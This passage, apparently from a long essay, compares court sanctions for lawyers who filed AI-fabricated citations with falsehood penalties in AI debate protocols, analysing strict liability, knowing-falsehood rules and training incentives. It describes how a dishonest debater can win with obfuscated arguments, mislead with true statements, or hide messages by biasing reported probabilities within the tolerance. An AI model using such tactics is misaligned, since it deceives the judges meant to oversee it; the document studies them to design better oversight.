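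The motions concerned discovery, which Rule 11 does not cover, so Judge Manasco used her inherent power. She found each lawyer's conduct "tantamount to bad faith". She reprimanded them publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to give copies of her order to their clients and colleagues, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases.

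Artigliere, a retired judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, object to this outcome in *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025). They point out that the motions described the law correctly, that the five bad citations did the other side little harm, and that the firm then reviewed 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. They doubt that it is reckless for a lawyer to trust an experienced partner's edits. Their criticism is strongest for the two lawyers who did not know ChatGPT had been used. The judge seems to describe a standard close to dishonesty, but she applied it to people whose main fault was failing to check the citations.

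### The appeals courts in 2026

The Sixth Circuit issued two decisions three weeks apart that show how much a lawyer's response can matter. In the first, *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.*, Judge Bush (2026) counted more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations in appeals over a city fireworks show. One citation led to a case about a dispute between bakeries. The court ordered the two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to supply copies of their authorities and explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. The lawyers refused, saying the order was void because it lacked a judge's signature, and accused the court of harassment.

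The court used two powers. Rule 38 of the appellate rules allows it to award costs and legal fees for a frivolous appeal, even an unintentionally frivolous one. Rule 38 does not allow fines, so the court imposed those under its inherent power, which required a finding of bad faith. It had to find that the case lacked merit, that the lawyers knew or should have known this, and that they had an improper motive. The court reasoned that any reasonable lawyer knows a case is meritless if its only authority is imaginary. It inferred the motive from the lawyers' attempt to win a result that the law did not allow, and noted their refusal to explain the citations. The refusal is better evidence of motive, because lawyers who were merely careless would also have tried to win with the fake cases. Each lawyer had to pay $15,000, and together they owed the other side's legal fees and double its costs.

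Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a defendant who couldn't afford one in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), behaved very differently. He filed a brief with the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", CoCounsel being Westlaw's AI tool. The brief attributed three invented quotations to real authorities and said the court had reversed a sentencing decision that it had upheld. Howe answered the court's questions on time, accepted full responsibility and had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. The court thanked him for his candour and made no finding of bad faith. It still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and asked the chief judge to consider discipline.

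The Seventh Circuit had been more lenient a few days earlier in *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration case (text on FindLaw). The brief cited two non-existent cases and a false quotation. According to the National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), the lawyer denied at the hearing that she had used AI. She later wrote that she had copied the citations from another brief, which she could not find, and apologised. The judges called her denial "plausible" (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief*). They admonished her but took no further action.

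So Howe, who admitted everything, fared worse than a lawyer whose explanation nobody could check. Neither court required bad faith, and in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions*, Bobb (2026) attributes the difference mainly to the harm. Howe's errors delayed a publicly funded criminal appeal, whereas the errors in *Dec* were in a passage on the standard of review and did not affect the outcome.

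| Case | What the lawyers did | Main power used | Finding on state of mind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | Defended fake cases after others questioned them | Rule 11 | Subjective bad faith | $5,000 fine, letters to client and judges |
| *Cohen* (2024) | Filed the client's citations unchecked | Rule 11 | Carelessness | No sanction |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | One added fake citations, two failed to catch them | Inherent power | "Tantamount to bad faith" | Reprimand, removal, bar referral |
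| *Whiting* (March 2026) | Filed many fakes and refused to explain | Rule 38 and inherent power | Bad faith | $15,000 each, fees, double costs |
| *Gentry* (March 2026) | Filed unchecked citations and apologised | Rule 11 | None needed | Fines of $250 and $1,000 |
| *Dec* (March 2026) | Copied unchecked citations and apologised | Admonition only | Denial of AI use found plausible | No further sanction |
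| *Farris* (April 2026) | Filed false quotations and admitted it | Control of appointed lawyers | No finding of bad faith | Removal, no pay, referral |

Later rulings have not set a consistent penalty. *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit soon imposed its own fine of $5,000 for two briefs containing fabrications from ChatGPT. Municipal Minute (2026), a blog on local-government law, adds that the judges admonished but did not sanction the lawyer who had written the brief, and referred the matter to a disciplinary commission for lawyers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a more recent case, in which a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last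 minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

### How judges infer a state of mind

In all these cases, judges had to rely on what the lawyers did and how they explained it. An unchecked citation is good evidence of carelessness but weak evidence of lying, because people also skip checks when they trust a source. Failing to check becomes more serious as the risk becomes better known. In 2023 a lawyer could plausibly say he didn't know ChatGPT invented cases. By 2026 the Sixth Circuit called the dangers "well documented" and treated Howe's unfamiliarity with his AI tool as part of the problem.

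A judge can learn more from how a lawyer responds to a warning. Rule 11 covers "later advocating" a filing as well as submitting it, and Castel held that compliance does not depend only on the moment of filing. A lawyer who repeats a citation after an opponent has called it fake is making a new claim with reason to doubt it. But a poor response to a warning does not always lead to a finding of dishonesty. In *Lacey*, Wilner asked about two suspicious citations, and the lawyers corrected those two but left other false ones in place. Artigliere and Hamilton report that he ordered their firms to pay about $31,000 but accepted the lawyers' apologies and sanctioned none of them personally.

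Changes in a lawyer's story can also suggest dishonesty, as they did in *Mata*. They are a less reliable sign, because people sometimes discover the real cause of a mistake late, as Business Guides did with its false accusations of copying.

Repetition helps show that a falsehood was knowing only if the lawyer knew about the earlier error. One lawyer in Rodriguez's survey put fake citations into eleven filings, but someone who never checks could do that without suspecting a mistake. After a judge or opponent has pointed out the first fake, a second is much harder to excuse. Irion and Egli had both faced discipline for a lack of candour before the *Whiting* decision, and Bush treated that history as a reason for harsher sanctions.

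### Has deterrence failed?

Rodriguez argues that Rule 11 is failing to deter fabricated citations. He lists 50 federal cases between June 2023 and November 2025 in which judges decided whether to sanction lawyers under the rule for AI fabrications. Judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in 43 cases, used other powers in two and imposed nothing in five. The list leaves out cases that ended with only a warning, so it overstates how often judges punish the fabrications they find. Fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. Orders to pay the other side's legal costs were sometimes much larger, reaching $85,567.75 for a lawyer whose fabrications ran through four related cases.

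He relies on the theory that penalties deter when they are certain, severe and swift. Small fines may not outweigh the time a lawyer saves by skipping the checks. He proposes letting judges award legal fees when they act on their own initiative, and removing the 21-day window for withdrawing a filing if it cites non-existent authorities. He also wants the objective standard to apply whenever judges act on their own initiative, which would end the Second Circuit's bad-faith requirement. Under that requirement, he warns, lawyers can escape penalties by showing that they honestly believed the fabricated cases were real.

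His own list suggests that this last change would make a modest difference. Eight of the 50 rulings came from courts in the Second Circuit, and six of those led to sanctions, compared with 39 of the 42 from other courts. The Second Circuit's lower rate is what he would expect, but it depends on two cases, *Cohen* and a later one that followed it.

The main argument for keeping the bad-faith requirement is the Second Circuit's concern that lawyers would otherwise hold back honest evidence. This argument has little force for invented cases, since courts lose nothing if lawyers withhold them, but more for disputed facts. Rodriguez's proposal on withdrawal is limited to non-existent authorities, but his proposal on fault would cover every kind of filing, including sworn statements from clients whose honesty is hard to judge. A narrower amendment, with an objective standard only for claims that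 are quick to verify, would deal with fabrications while respecting the Second Circuit's concern.

Others think judges are already too severe. Artigliere and Hamilton want sanctions to depend on the harm, each lawyer's knowledge and role, and how quickly the lawyer put things right. They would usually spare lawyers who were merely negligent the harsher penalties. They quote Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, who sees an "overreaction" and compares missing an AI error to missing a first-year lawyer's mistake.

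The number of cases has grown quickly. Rodriguez's list has one ruling from 2023, six from 2024 and 43 from the first eleven months of 2025. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit said the problem "shows no sign of abating", and Bush took the continuing cases as proof that smaller fines had been inadequate.

These counts show that the penalties have not stopped the problem and that it is taking up more of judges' time, but not that the penalties have had no effect. Lawyers' use of AI was growing too. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54 per cent of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for fabrications. If ten times as many filings involve AI and five times as many contain fake cases, the share of AI-assisted filings with fake cases has halved even though the count has risen. To test the penalties,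 we would need to compare that share under different penalties, which the list does not allow because it contains only filings that went wrong.

### What carries over to AI debate

The courts' procedure suits AI debate well. In *Johnson v. Dunn* and *Whiting*, the opposing side raised doubts about the citations, as a rival debater would. The judges could check them without settling the larger dispute. A challenge also produces evidence about fault, because the debater must then withdraw the claim or repeat it.

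However, opponents can miss fabricated citations. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) reports that in *Dec* the other side's lawyers failed to notice the fake cases, which the judges said "gives us pause". Refuting fabrications can also cost far more than producing them. In one case in Rodriguez's survey, the other side spent $23,495.90 on dealing with 28 false or misleading citations, or about $840 each. This weakens the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, even for claims as easy to check as these. The problem would be worst in a debate with a strict length limit, because each refutation uses space that the opponent needs for its own argument.

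The penalties carry over less well. A lawyer has a licence, a reputation, future clients and a standing duty to check, and can read about *Mata* and change habits before making the same mistake. A debater in training is shaped only by its reward, so a reprimand or a referral would do nothing unless someone converted it into a deduction from that reward. But training can apply the same deduction in thousands of debates, far more consistently than courts punish lawyers. The failure of occasional fines to stop fake citations is therefore weak evidence about whether penalties would work on debaters.

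Copying the courts' leniency for remorse is also risky. Judges reduce sanctions for lawyers who apologise, partly because a sincere apology suggests that the lawyer will be more careful. If apologising reduced a debater's penalty, training would reward apologies whether or not the debater made fewer false claims afterwards.

In the court cases, a person trusted a machine that had made up the citation, and the judge asked what the person knew. An AI debater that makes up a citation itself cannot use the excuse that it trusted a faulty tool. Under a knowing-falsehood rule, the judge would have to ask whether the model took the citation to be false when it produced it.

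## Penalising every claim that proves false

Courts rarely impose strict liability for false statements, but it is common in the theory of AI debate. Under the main protocols (the rules for running a debate), a debater loses if the judge checks one of its claims and finds it wrong. None of them includes a step to find out what the debater believed. They differ in how much error they allow and which side has to find the mistake.

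### A judge who assumes one side is honest

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate in late 2019, using people as the debaters. The debates were about short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

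In the early, free-form debates, the dishonest side often got away with ignoring awkward questions or pretending to misunderstand them. The team therefore made debaters set out their arguments as short claims. Each round focused on one disputed claim from the previous round, and the last round decided the whole debate. The team also told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. Under that assumption, a debater should lose if the judge finds compelling evidence that it lied or misled, and the judge can accept anything both debaters agree on.

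Although this instruction mentions lying, the judge doesn't have to work out what either debater believed. The honest debater in these experiments was supposed to know the right answer and tell the truth, so it should have had no false beliefs to report, and any false claim must then have come from the dishonest debater. In the drug-trial debate, the page from the appendix would be enough for A to lose. The judge would not weigh up the rest of A's case, a task that Barnes and colleagues think can be much harder than detecting a lie.

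The assumption may be false, since both debaters could be lying, but the rule can still make honesty the best strategy. Suppose the protocol treats the debaters alike and an honest debater beats any dishonest one more than half the time. If both debaters lie, at least one wins no more than half the time and would do better by switching to honesty. If only one lies, it wins less than half the time and could get an even chance by copying its opponent. Mutual honesty is therefore the only case in which neither has a reason to change. The judge may handle a debate between two liars badly, but that doesn't affect which strategy is best.

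This argument describes an equilibrium that training must first reach. Early on, both models may make many false claims, knowingly or not, and the judge would accept any false claim they agreed on. Barnes and colleagues say they have not resolved how the assumption would affect machine learning. The argument also takes for granted that honesty wins more than half the time, which the experiments were meant to establish.

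### Checking a reported probability

For some problems, honesty provably has this advantage. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) improves on the original 2018 result, which gave both debaters unlimited computing power. In its protocols, an honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem alone would take, even if its opponent's power is unlimited. The judge checks only one step of the work, however many there are.

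In the simplest version, debater A writes out every step of its reasoning, debater B names one step as wrong, and the judge checks it. A loses if the step is wrong and wins if it is right. This version assumes that human judges always give the same answer to the same question. Because people disagree, another version treats their answers as random. The debaters work through an agreed procedure in which some steps call for human judgement, and A claims that the procedure would end in "yes" at least two times out of three.

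1. At each step, A reports the probability that the result is "yes", given the results so far.
2. The debaters together generate a random number that neither controls. It turns A's probability into a definite "yes" or "no", and the debate moves on.
3. B can stop the debate at any step and challenge the probability A has just reported.
4. If B does so, the judge puts that step to many people and works out the share who say "yes". A loses if this share differs from its reported probability by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise wins.
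5. If B never makes a challenge, the result of the last step decides the debate.

The number d depends on K, which measures how sensitive the procedure is to people's opinions. If K is 1, a shift of one percentage point in people's answers at every step changes the chance of a final "yes" by at most one point. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, so when K is 1 an error of 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, is enough to lose.

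Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. A reviews the published studies and leaves one out because of a clear flaw in its methods. It must then report how likely a person is to agree that the study has this flaw. Suppose the true figure is 75 per cent, A reports 75.05 per cent, B challenges, and the judge's sample gives 74.94 per cent. The difference of 0.11 points is small enough for A to win. If A had reported 76 per cent, it would have lost, whether it had exaggerated on purpose or estimated badly.

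The protocol needs this tolerance because even honest estimates are slightly off. Half of it, 1/(8d), covers the error in A's estimate, and the other half covers the error in the judge's sample. B also has some protection, because it should challenge only if its estimate differs from A's by at least 1/(2d), a gap large enough that an honest challenge rarely fails. Errors too small for B to notice do little harm, because the choice of d ensures that together they change the chance of a final "yes" by less than one percentage point.

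A tolerance of this kind differs from a defence of good faith, because a debater that deliberately shades its figure by half the tolerance will probably escape penalty, while a careful one that misses by twice the tolerance will probably lose. But strict liability is much less harsh when a careful debater can make such a miss very unlikely, as it can here by basing its estimate on more samples. With the sample size used in the proof, an honest A has at most a 2 per cent chance of exceeding its half of the tolerance at any point in the debate.

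If the right answer is "yes", an honest A wins at least 60 per cent of the time against any opponent. If it is "no", A wins at most 40 per cent of the time against an honest B. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had a computer check a version of this theorem in the proof language Lean.

The theorem assumes that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, which the paper concedes may credit AI systems with too much power. It also treats human judgement as the standard of truth, so if most people make the same mistake about a study, a debater that reports what they should have concluded will lose. Conference slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such biases as a topic for future work.

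The checks also require many human answers. The number does not grow with the length of the procedure, but the formula in the proof, 192d² log 100, gives about 20 million answers for a single challenge when K is 1. A practical version could probably use fewer, because the proof uses cautious bounds, but distinguishing 75 per cent from 75.2 per cent by polling people always takes a very large sample.

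### A flaw that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires A to set out its whole argument in steps that a person could check, which may take a huge amount of writing. Splitting a claim into parts and pursuing only one of them, as in the prime-counting debate, takes far less, but it works only if B can tell which part is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how a dishonest debater, A, can exploit this. In the example, x is the product of two very large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. One of these ten claims must be false. The other debater, B, knows this but would have to factor x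 to say which one.

B can only guess. A divides the chosen range into ten more, and B guesses again. After six rounds, B has a one-in-a-million chance of having picked the range containing the false claim every time. This creates the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the judge will almost certainly check a true claim and declare A the winner, although both debaters know that A is wrong.

Strict liability doesn't help here, because nobody can show which claim is false. The judge also can't penalise A whenever B insists there is a mistake somewhere, since B could say that about any long and honest argument. The example is awkward for the knowing-falsehood rule too. A knows that x is not prime, so its overall claim is a knowing falsehood. But A can sincerely think that any particular range probably contains no factor, so the false claim supporting the overall one may not be a knowing falsehood.

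The problem also arose in the physics experiments, where the rules treated an argument as correct unless the opponent could point to a flaw. Barnes and colleagues realised that a dishonest debater could therefore make up a very large argument with a small flaw in it, and had no solution at the time.

### Making the claimant find the error

Prover-estimator debate deals with this by giving B an easier job. A, the prover, still divides its claim into smaller ones, but B, the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true. B can therefore indicate that there is a mistake somewhere without saying where. A then picks one of the smaller claims to pursue and says whether B's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

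In the next round, A divides that smaller claim and B estimates the new parts. If these estimates don't fit the probability B gave before, A gains in proportion to the discrepancy if it named the right direction, and loses in proportion if it named the wrong one. In the last round, a human judgement replaces B's new estimates. The stakes rise each round so that an honest A can recover its earlier losses once B's errors are revealed. A also receives an opening reward that depends on how well its answer agrees with B's first estimate.

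In the example of the ten ranges, B can say that exactly one of A's claims is false and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being false. A will probably pick a range that contains no factor. B's estimate of a 90 per cent chance that the claim is true was then only ten points too low, and if A does this again, B's next estimate will be off by about one point. A therefore gains very little. To do well, it would have to find a substantial error in B's figures, which it can't do without knowing where the factor is. The burden of finding the error has moved from the challenger to the debater that made the claim, much as section 11 of the Securities Act makes directors prove that they took care.

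An honest prover can count on winning only if it knows the answers to all the smaller questions and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100, because a single wrong step invalidates the proof.

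A dishonest prover does badly on average even if its argument is unstable. The drawback is that an honest prover may also lose if the only correct argument it can find is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. They suggest that a future protocol could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

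The guarantee has other limits. It covers average performance over many questions, so A could still get away with a false answer to a particular one. B's winning strategy may depend on A's, which complicates training. The computing power B needs rises steeply with the number of parts, q, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q). For ten parts that factor is more than a billion, so A can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which undermined its main theorem. A version dated July 2026 corrects this.

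### Sampling from a robust argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a newer, simpler protocol for the same class of problems. A divides its claim into parts and states an answer for each. B calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers, and A loses immediately if the result exceeds an agreed limit, ρ. Otherwise B picks one part at random, with odds set by that calculation, and A must divide that part in the same way. At the lowest level, the judge checks the remaining claim, and A loses if it is wrong.

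Suppose A says that 200 of the 300 papers on a question support its conclusion, and that a majority is enough to establish it. If there is no majority, A must have misreported at least 50 of the 200, so B has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false claim by checking one of the 200 at random. If A says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the conclusion, one misreported paper could overturn the majority, and B would need to check all 50. A loses for relying on such a sensitive argument, even if every paper says what A claims.

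B only has to understand how the argument fits together, not which paper A misreported, so A gains nothing by hiding the flaw. If the argument has k levels, each debate exposes a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1/ρᵏ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is one in 1,024, and 5,000 debates would expose the falsehood with more than 99 per cent probability. Checking everything would be far slower, because if each claim had 99 parts, there would be more than nine billion claims at the bottom level.

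Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol makes honesty the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the opponent does. The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions, because any reliable method needs a number of questions roughly proportional to ρᵏ. No penalty rule can therefore avoid the need to check most of an argument with 100 essential steps, unless the judge has another source of information about them.

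However, the protocol's guarantee for an honest A assumes that A answers every part correctly, so it leaves no margin for innocent error. Suppose A is right that most of the 300 papers support its conclusion but has misread two of the 200 it counts. B will pick one of those two papers in 1 per cent of debates, and A will then lose despite having the right answer. If A were wrong about the majority, it would lose at least 25 per cent of the time.

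These rates are easy to tell apart over many debates, but a rule that tolerates no errors separates them poorly. If A fails when even one of 20 debates exposes an error, the honest A fails about 18 per cent of the time and the dishonest A more than 99 per cent. Forgiving one exposed error reduces the honest A's failure rate to less than 2 per cent and still catches the dishonest A about 98 per cent of the time. An allowance like this can protect sincere debaters without anyone judging their sincerity.

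### What a strict rule needs

A strict rule can work only if claims are precise enough to be false, and claims in ordinary language often aren't. In one physics debate, a debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. If it means the ice alone, the displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means both, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked.

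Judges can't just penalise ambiguity, because even honest debaters can't avoid it, especially when the rules limit an argument to 250 characters. Barnes and colleagues tried to make debaters commit to one meaning by letting the opponent question separate copies of them. The same difficulty could arise in the drug trial. After B produces the appendix, A could reply that abnormal blood tests don't amount to liver failure, or that the patient had stopped taking the drug and so no longer counted as "treated". The regulator would need to define these terms before the debate, or require A to state its claim as a number, as doubly-efficient debate does.

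The judge must also be able to check the claim in the time available. Reading a page of an appendix takes a minute, and looking up a citation takes little longer. A claim that the drug will harm fewer than one patient in 100,000 over the next ten years may also be false, but nobody could prove that before the regulator has to decide. The rule would penalise false claims about the past much more often than false predictions, even though the predictions might matter more.

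The hardest condition to meet may be that an honest debater can avoid error. If it can't, it will lose along with the dishonest ones. A model that invents citations without realising it, for example, would not meet this condition. The theorems assume that an honest debater can find the right answers to within a small tolerance. In the physics experiments, the team favoured questions that its debaters understood deeply. It decided to avoid questions like one about slinkies, where videos clearly showed strange behaviour that nobody involved could explain. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how a strict rule would treat a debater that makes sincere mistakes.

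### Misleading with accurate statements

Even under ideal conditions, a debater can mislead the judge with true claims. In the physics debates, the dishonest debater would break the problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The rule about assuming one honest debater covers misleading as well as lying, but the judge still has to recognise when a true statement is misleading.

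Holland and colleagues found that the tolerance in doubly-efficient debate also allows hidden messages. To signal which of two statements about some other matter is true, A can add a tiny amount to every probability it reports if the first is true, and subtract the same amount if the second is. As long as this bias is below 1/(16d), it changes A's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. But the bias is always in the same direction, so the evidence builds up over the debate, roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the bias. When K is 1, the bias must stay below about 0.04 percentage points, and the message would take roughly six million steps to become clear.

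This result concerns how much information the record of the debate contains, not whether a judge would notice or believe it. Holland and colleagues also give an example that is closer to persuasion. A debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. It has many accurate ways to do so and chooses evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge but may also form an untested view of its maintenance.

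They propose a partial remedy for the hidden bias. Innocent sampling errors fall on both sides of the truth and largely cancel out, whereas a deliberate bias does not. B can therefore also challenge A's average error over the last N steps. The tolerance for this average is only 1/(4d√N), which over 100 steps is a tenth of the tolerance for a single step. The guarantee applies to biases of at least 1/(d√N), so N must be more than 256 before it covers any bias that A could previously use safely. Averaging over more steps catches smaller biases but gives the judge more to check.

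The remedy is still a form of strict liability, because a debater whose honest estimates are always slightly too high would also lose. It also does not address the bridge example, where every statement could be exactly right.

Perjury law has a similar gap. In 1966 Samuel Bronston testified about the assets of the film company he ran, which had sought protection from its creditors. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was also true, but he left out the personal account he had kept in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury.

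In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Bronston's perjury conviction. The perjury statute covers only statements that the witness does not believe to be true, so intending to mislead was not enough. The Court thought the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston had not answered the question and asked it again. It did not want juries to guess whether a true answer was meant to mislead, and it worried that witnesses would be unsure what they could safely say.

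The Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) concerned a different law, which bans false statements to certain financial bodies. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, but told a federal agency that he had borrowed $110,000. The Court held that the law does not cover statements that are misleading but not false. It returned the case to the lower court to decide whether Thompson's statements were false in context.

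A precise question can turn a half-truth into a falsehood. In *Bronston*, the trial judge gave the example of someone who enters a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. The Supreme Court doubted that this answer was even technically true. A debater can counter an evasive opponent by asking a question to which any misleading answer would also be false. The debater may do this better than Bronston's questioner did, because it may know as much about the subject as its opponent does.

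The literal-truth defence is easier to justify for a debater's answers to its opponent than for the argument it composes itself. The Supreme Court noted in *Bronston* that the law of fraud does punish people who create a false impression by selecting true statements. Those people choose and arrange what they say, while a witness mostly responds to what lawyers ask. A debater presenting its own case is in the same position as the person accused of fraud, because it also chooses and arranges what it says.

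Follow-up questions can help expose a misleading argument, but only if the opponent has a reason to ask them. In the bridge debate, the opponent is trying to show that the bridge is safe. Correcting a false impression about maintenance would use up the opponent's time and space without helping it win.

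## How a penalty changes what a debater will say

Training pushes a debater towards claims that raise its reward on average. A penalty for falsehood makes lies less rewarding, but it can also make silence more rewarding than a claim the debater thinks is probably true. How often each happens depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of receiving it.

### When a doubtful claim pays

Suppose a claim brings a debater a gain g, for example in extra votes from the judge, while silence brings nothing. The debater gives the claim probability p of being true. If the claim is false, the opponent proves this with probability q, and the debater then pays a penalty L. Under strict liability, the expected payoff from speaking is

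g − (1 − p)qL.

The debater gains by speaking only if this is positive, which means only if

p > 1 − g/(qL).

With g = 1, q = 0.5 and L = 10, the threshold is 0.8. A certain lie has an expected payoff of −4, so the penalty deters it. But a claim that the debater thinks is 75 per cent likely to be true also has a negative expected payoff, of −0.25. If debater A has read most of the trial report and thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that no treated patient had liver failure, it does better to say nothing. If its estimates are accurate, 75 of every 100 such claims it withholds from the judge will be true.

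The chance of exposure matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the opponent can prove only one falsehood in ten, a debater facing a penalty of 10 breaks even on a claim it is certain is false, and the penalty would have to rise to 50 to restore the confidence threshold of 0.8. A single penalty for all claims therefore favours claims that are hard to check. With L = 10, a debater needs 89 per cent confidence to make a claim that the opponent would disprove nine times in ten if it were false, but only 50 per cent if the opponent would disprove it one time in five.

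### When a lie pays

The knowing-falsehood rule ignores claims that the debater thinks are more likely true than false, so only claims with p below 0.5 are at risk. Even then, the debater pays only if the opponent proves the claim false and a lie detector flags it. If the detector flags a share s of lies (its true-positive rate), the expected payoff from a lie is

g − (1 − p)qsL.

With the same numbers, this is 1 − 5s(1 − p). The hardest lies to deter are claims the debater only just disbelieves, because nearly half of them turn out to be true. Deterring every lie requires s to exceed 0.4. If s is 0.3, the debater avoids claims it thinks are less than 33 per cent likely to be true but still makes those between 33 and 50 per cent. If s is below 0.2, the debater expects to gain even from claims it is certain are false. These figures assume s is fixed, but training a debater against a detector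 could change it.

The detector will also flag a share f of sincere claims, the false-positive rate. Even then, a sincere debater is penalised only if the claim proves false. A claim it believes with 75 per cent confidence therefore has an expected payoff of 1 − 1.25f, which is positive as long as f is below 0.8, so the rule deters few honest debaters in this example.

A larger penalty can make up for a weak detector. If s is only 0.1, any penalty above 40 deters every lie. But sincere debaters whom the detector wrongly flags also receive the larger penalty, so raising it works only if f is well below s. If the two rates are equal, the detector does not distinguish lies from mistakes, and the rule becomes strict liability with a lower chance of punishment.

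### Choosing the threshold first

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work backwards from the confidence they want to the penalty that produces it. They argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so guessing always pays. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

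p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9.

The deduction has to be larger in a debate than on a test because the judge, unlike a test marker, doesn't know the answers. If the judge gives full credit for every falsehood that the opponent fails to disprove, the deduction has to be 1/(q(1 − t)) − 1. With a threshold (t) of 0.8 and a 50 per cent chance of exposure (q), that is 9 points instead of 4. An exposed debater also loses the point it would have earned, so its total loss is 10, as in the first example.

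Stating a threshold in the prompt does not reliably make models follow it. A follow-up study by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they were so overconfident that each would have scored higher by never answering.

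Smaller models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. Adding an instruction that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the models abstain slightly less. They barely used the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct. A debater that often stays silent may likewise be responding to the wording of its instructions rather than to the penalty.

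Larger models seem to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, though imperfectly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, given no threshold, tended to abstain once its confidence fell below about 39 per cent. In a statistical model of decisions under a stated threshold, one extra point of confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold.

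Training can increase the penalty's effect, but GRPO, a common training method, can also make the penalty's size irrelevant. GRPO generates several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, right answers get 1 and wrong answers get −1. With a threshold of 0.9, they get 1 and −9. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the model learns the same thing from a penalty of 9 as from a penalty of 1.

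He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, identified this problem and removed the division. They also gradually shrank all rewards at high thresholds, which leaves the best decision unchanged but stops the largest penalties from destabilising training. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a four-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19 per cent of questions to about 49 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68 to 81 per cent, still below the 90 per cent required at the highest threshold. Anyone who adds a falsehood penalty to a debater's reward should check that the training method preserves the penalty's size. The danger is smaller if the reward also includes shares of the judge's votes, because the rewards then take more than two values.

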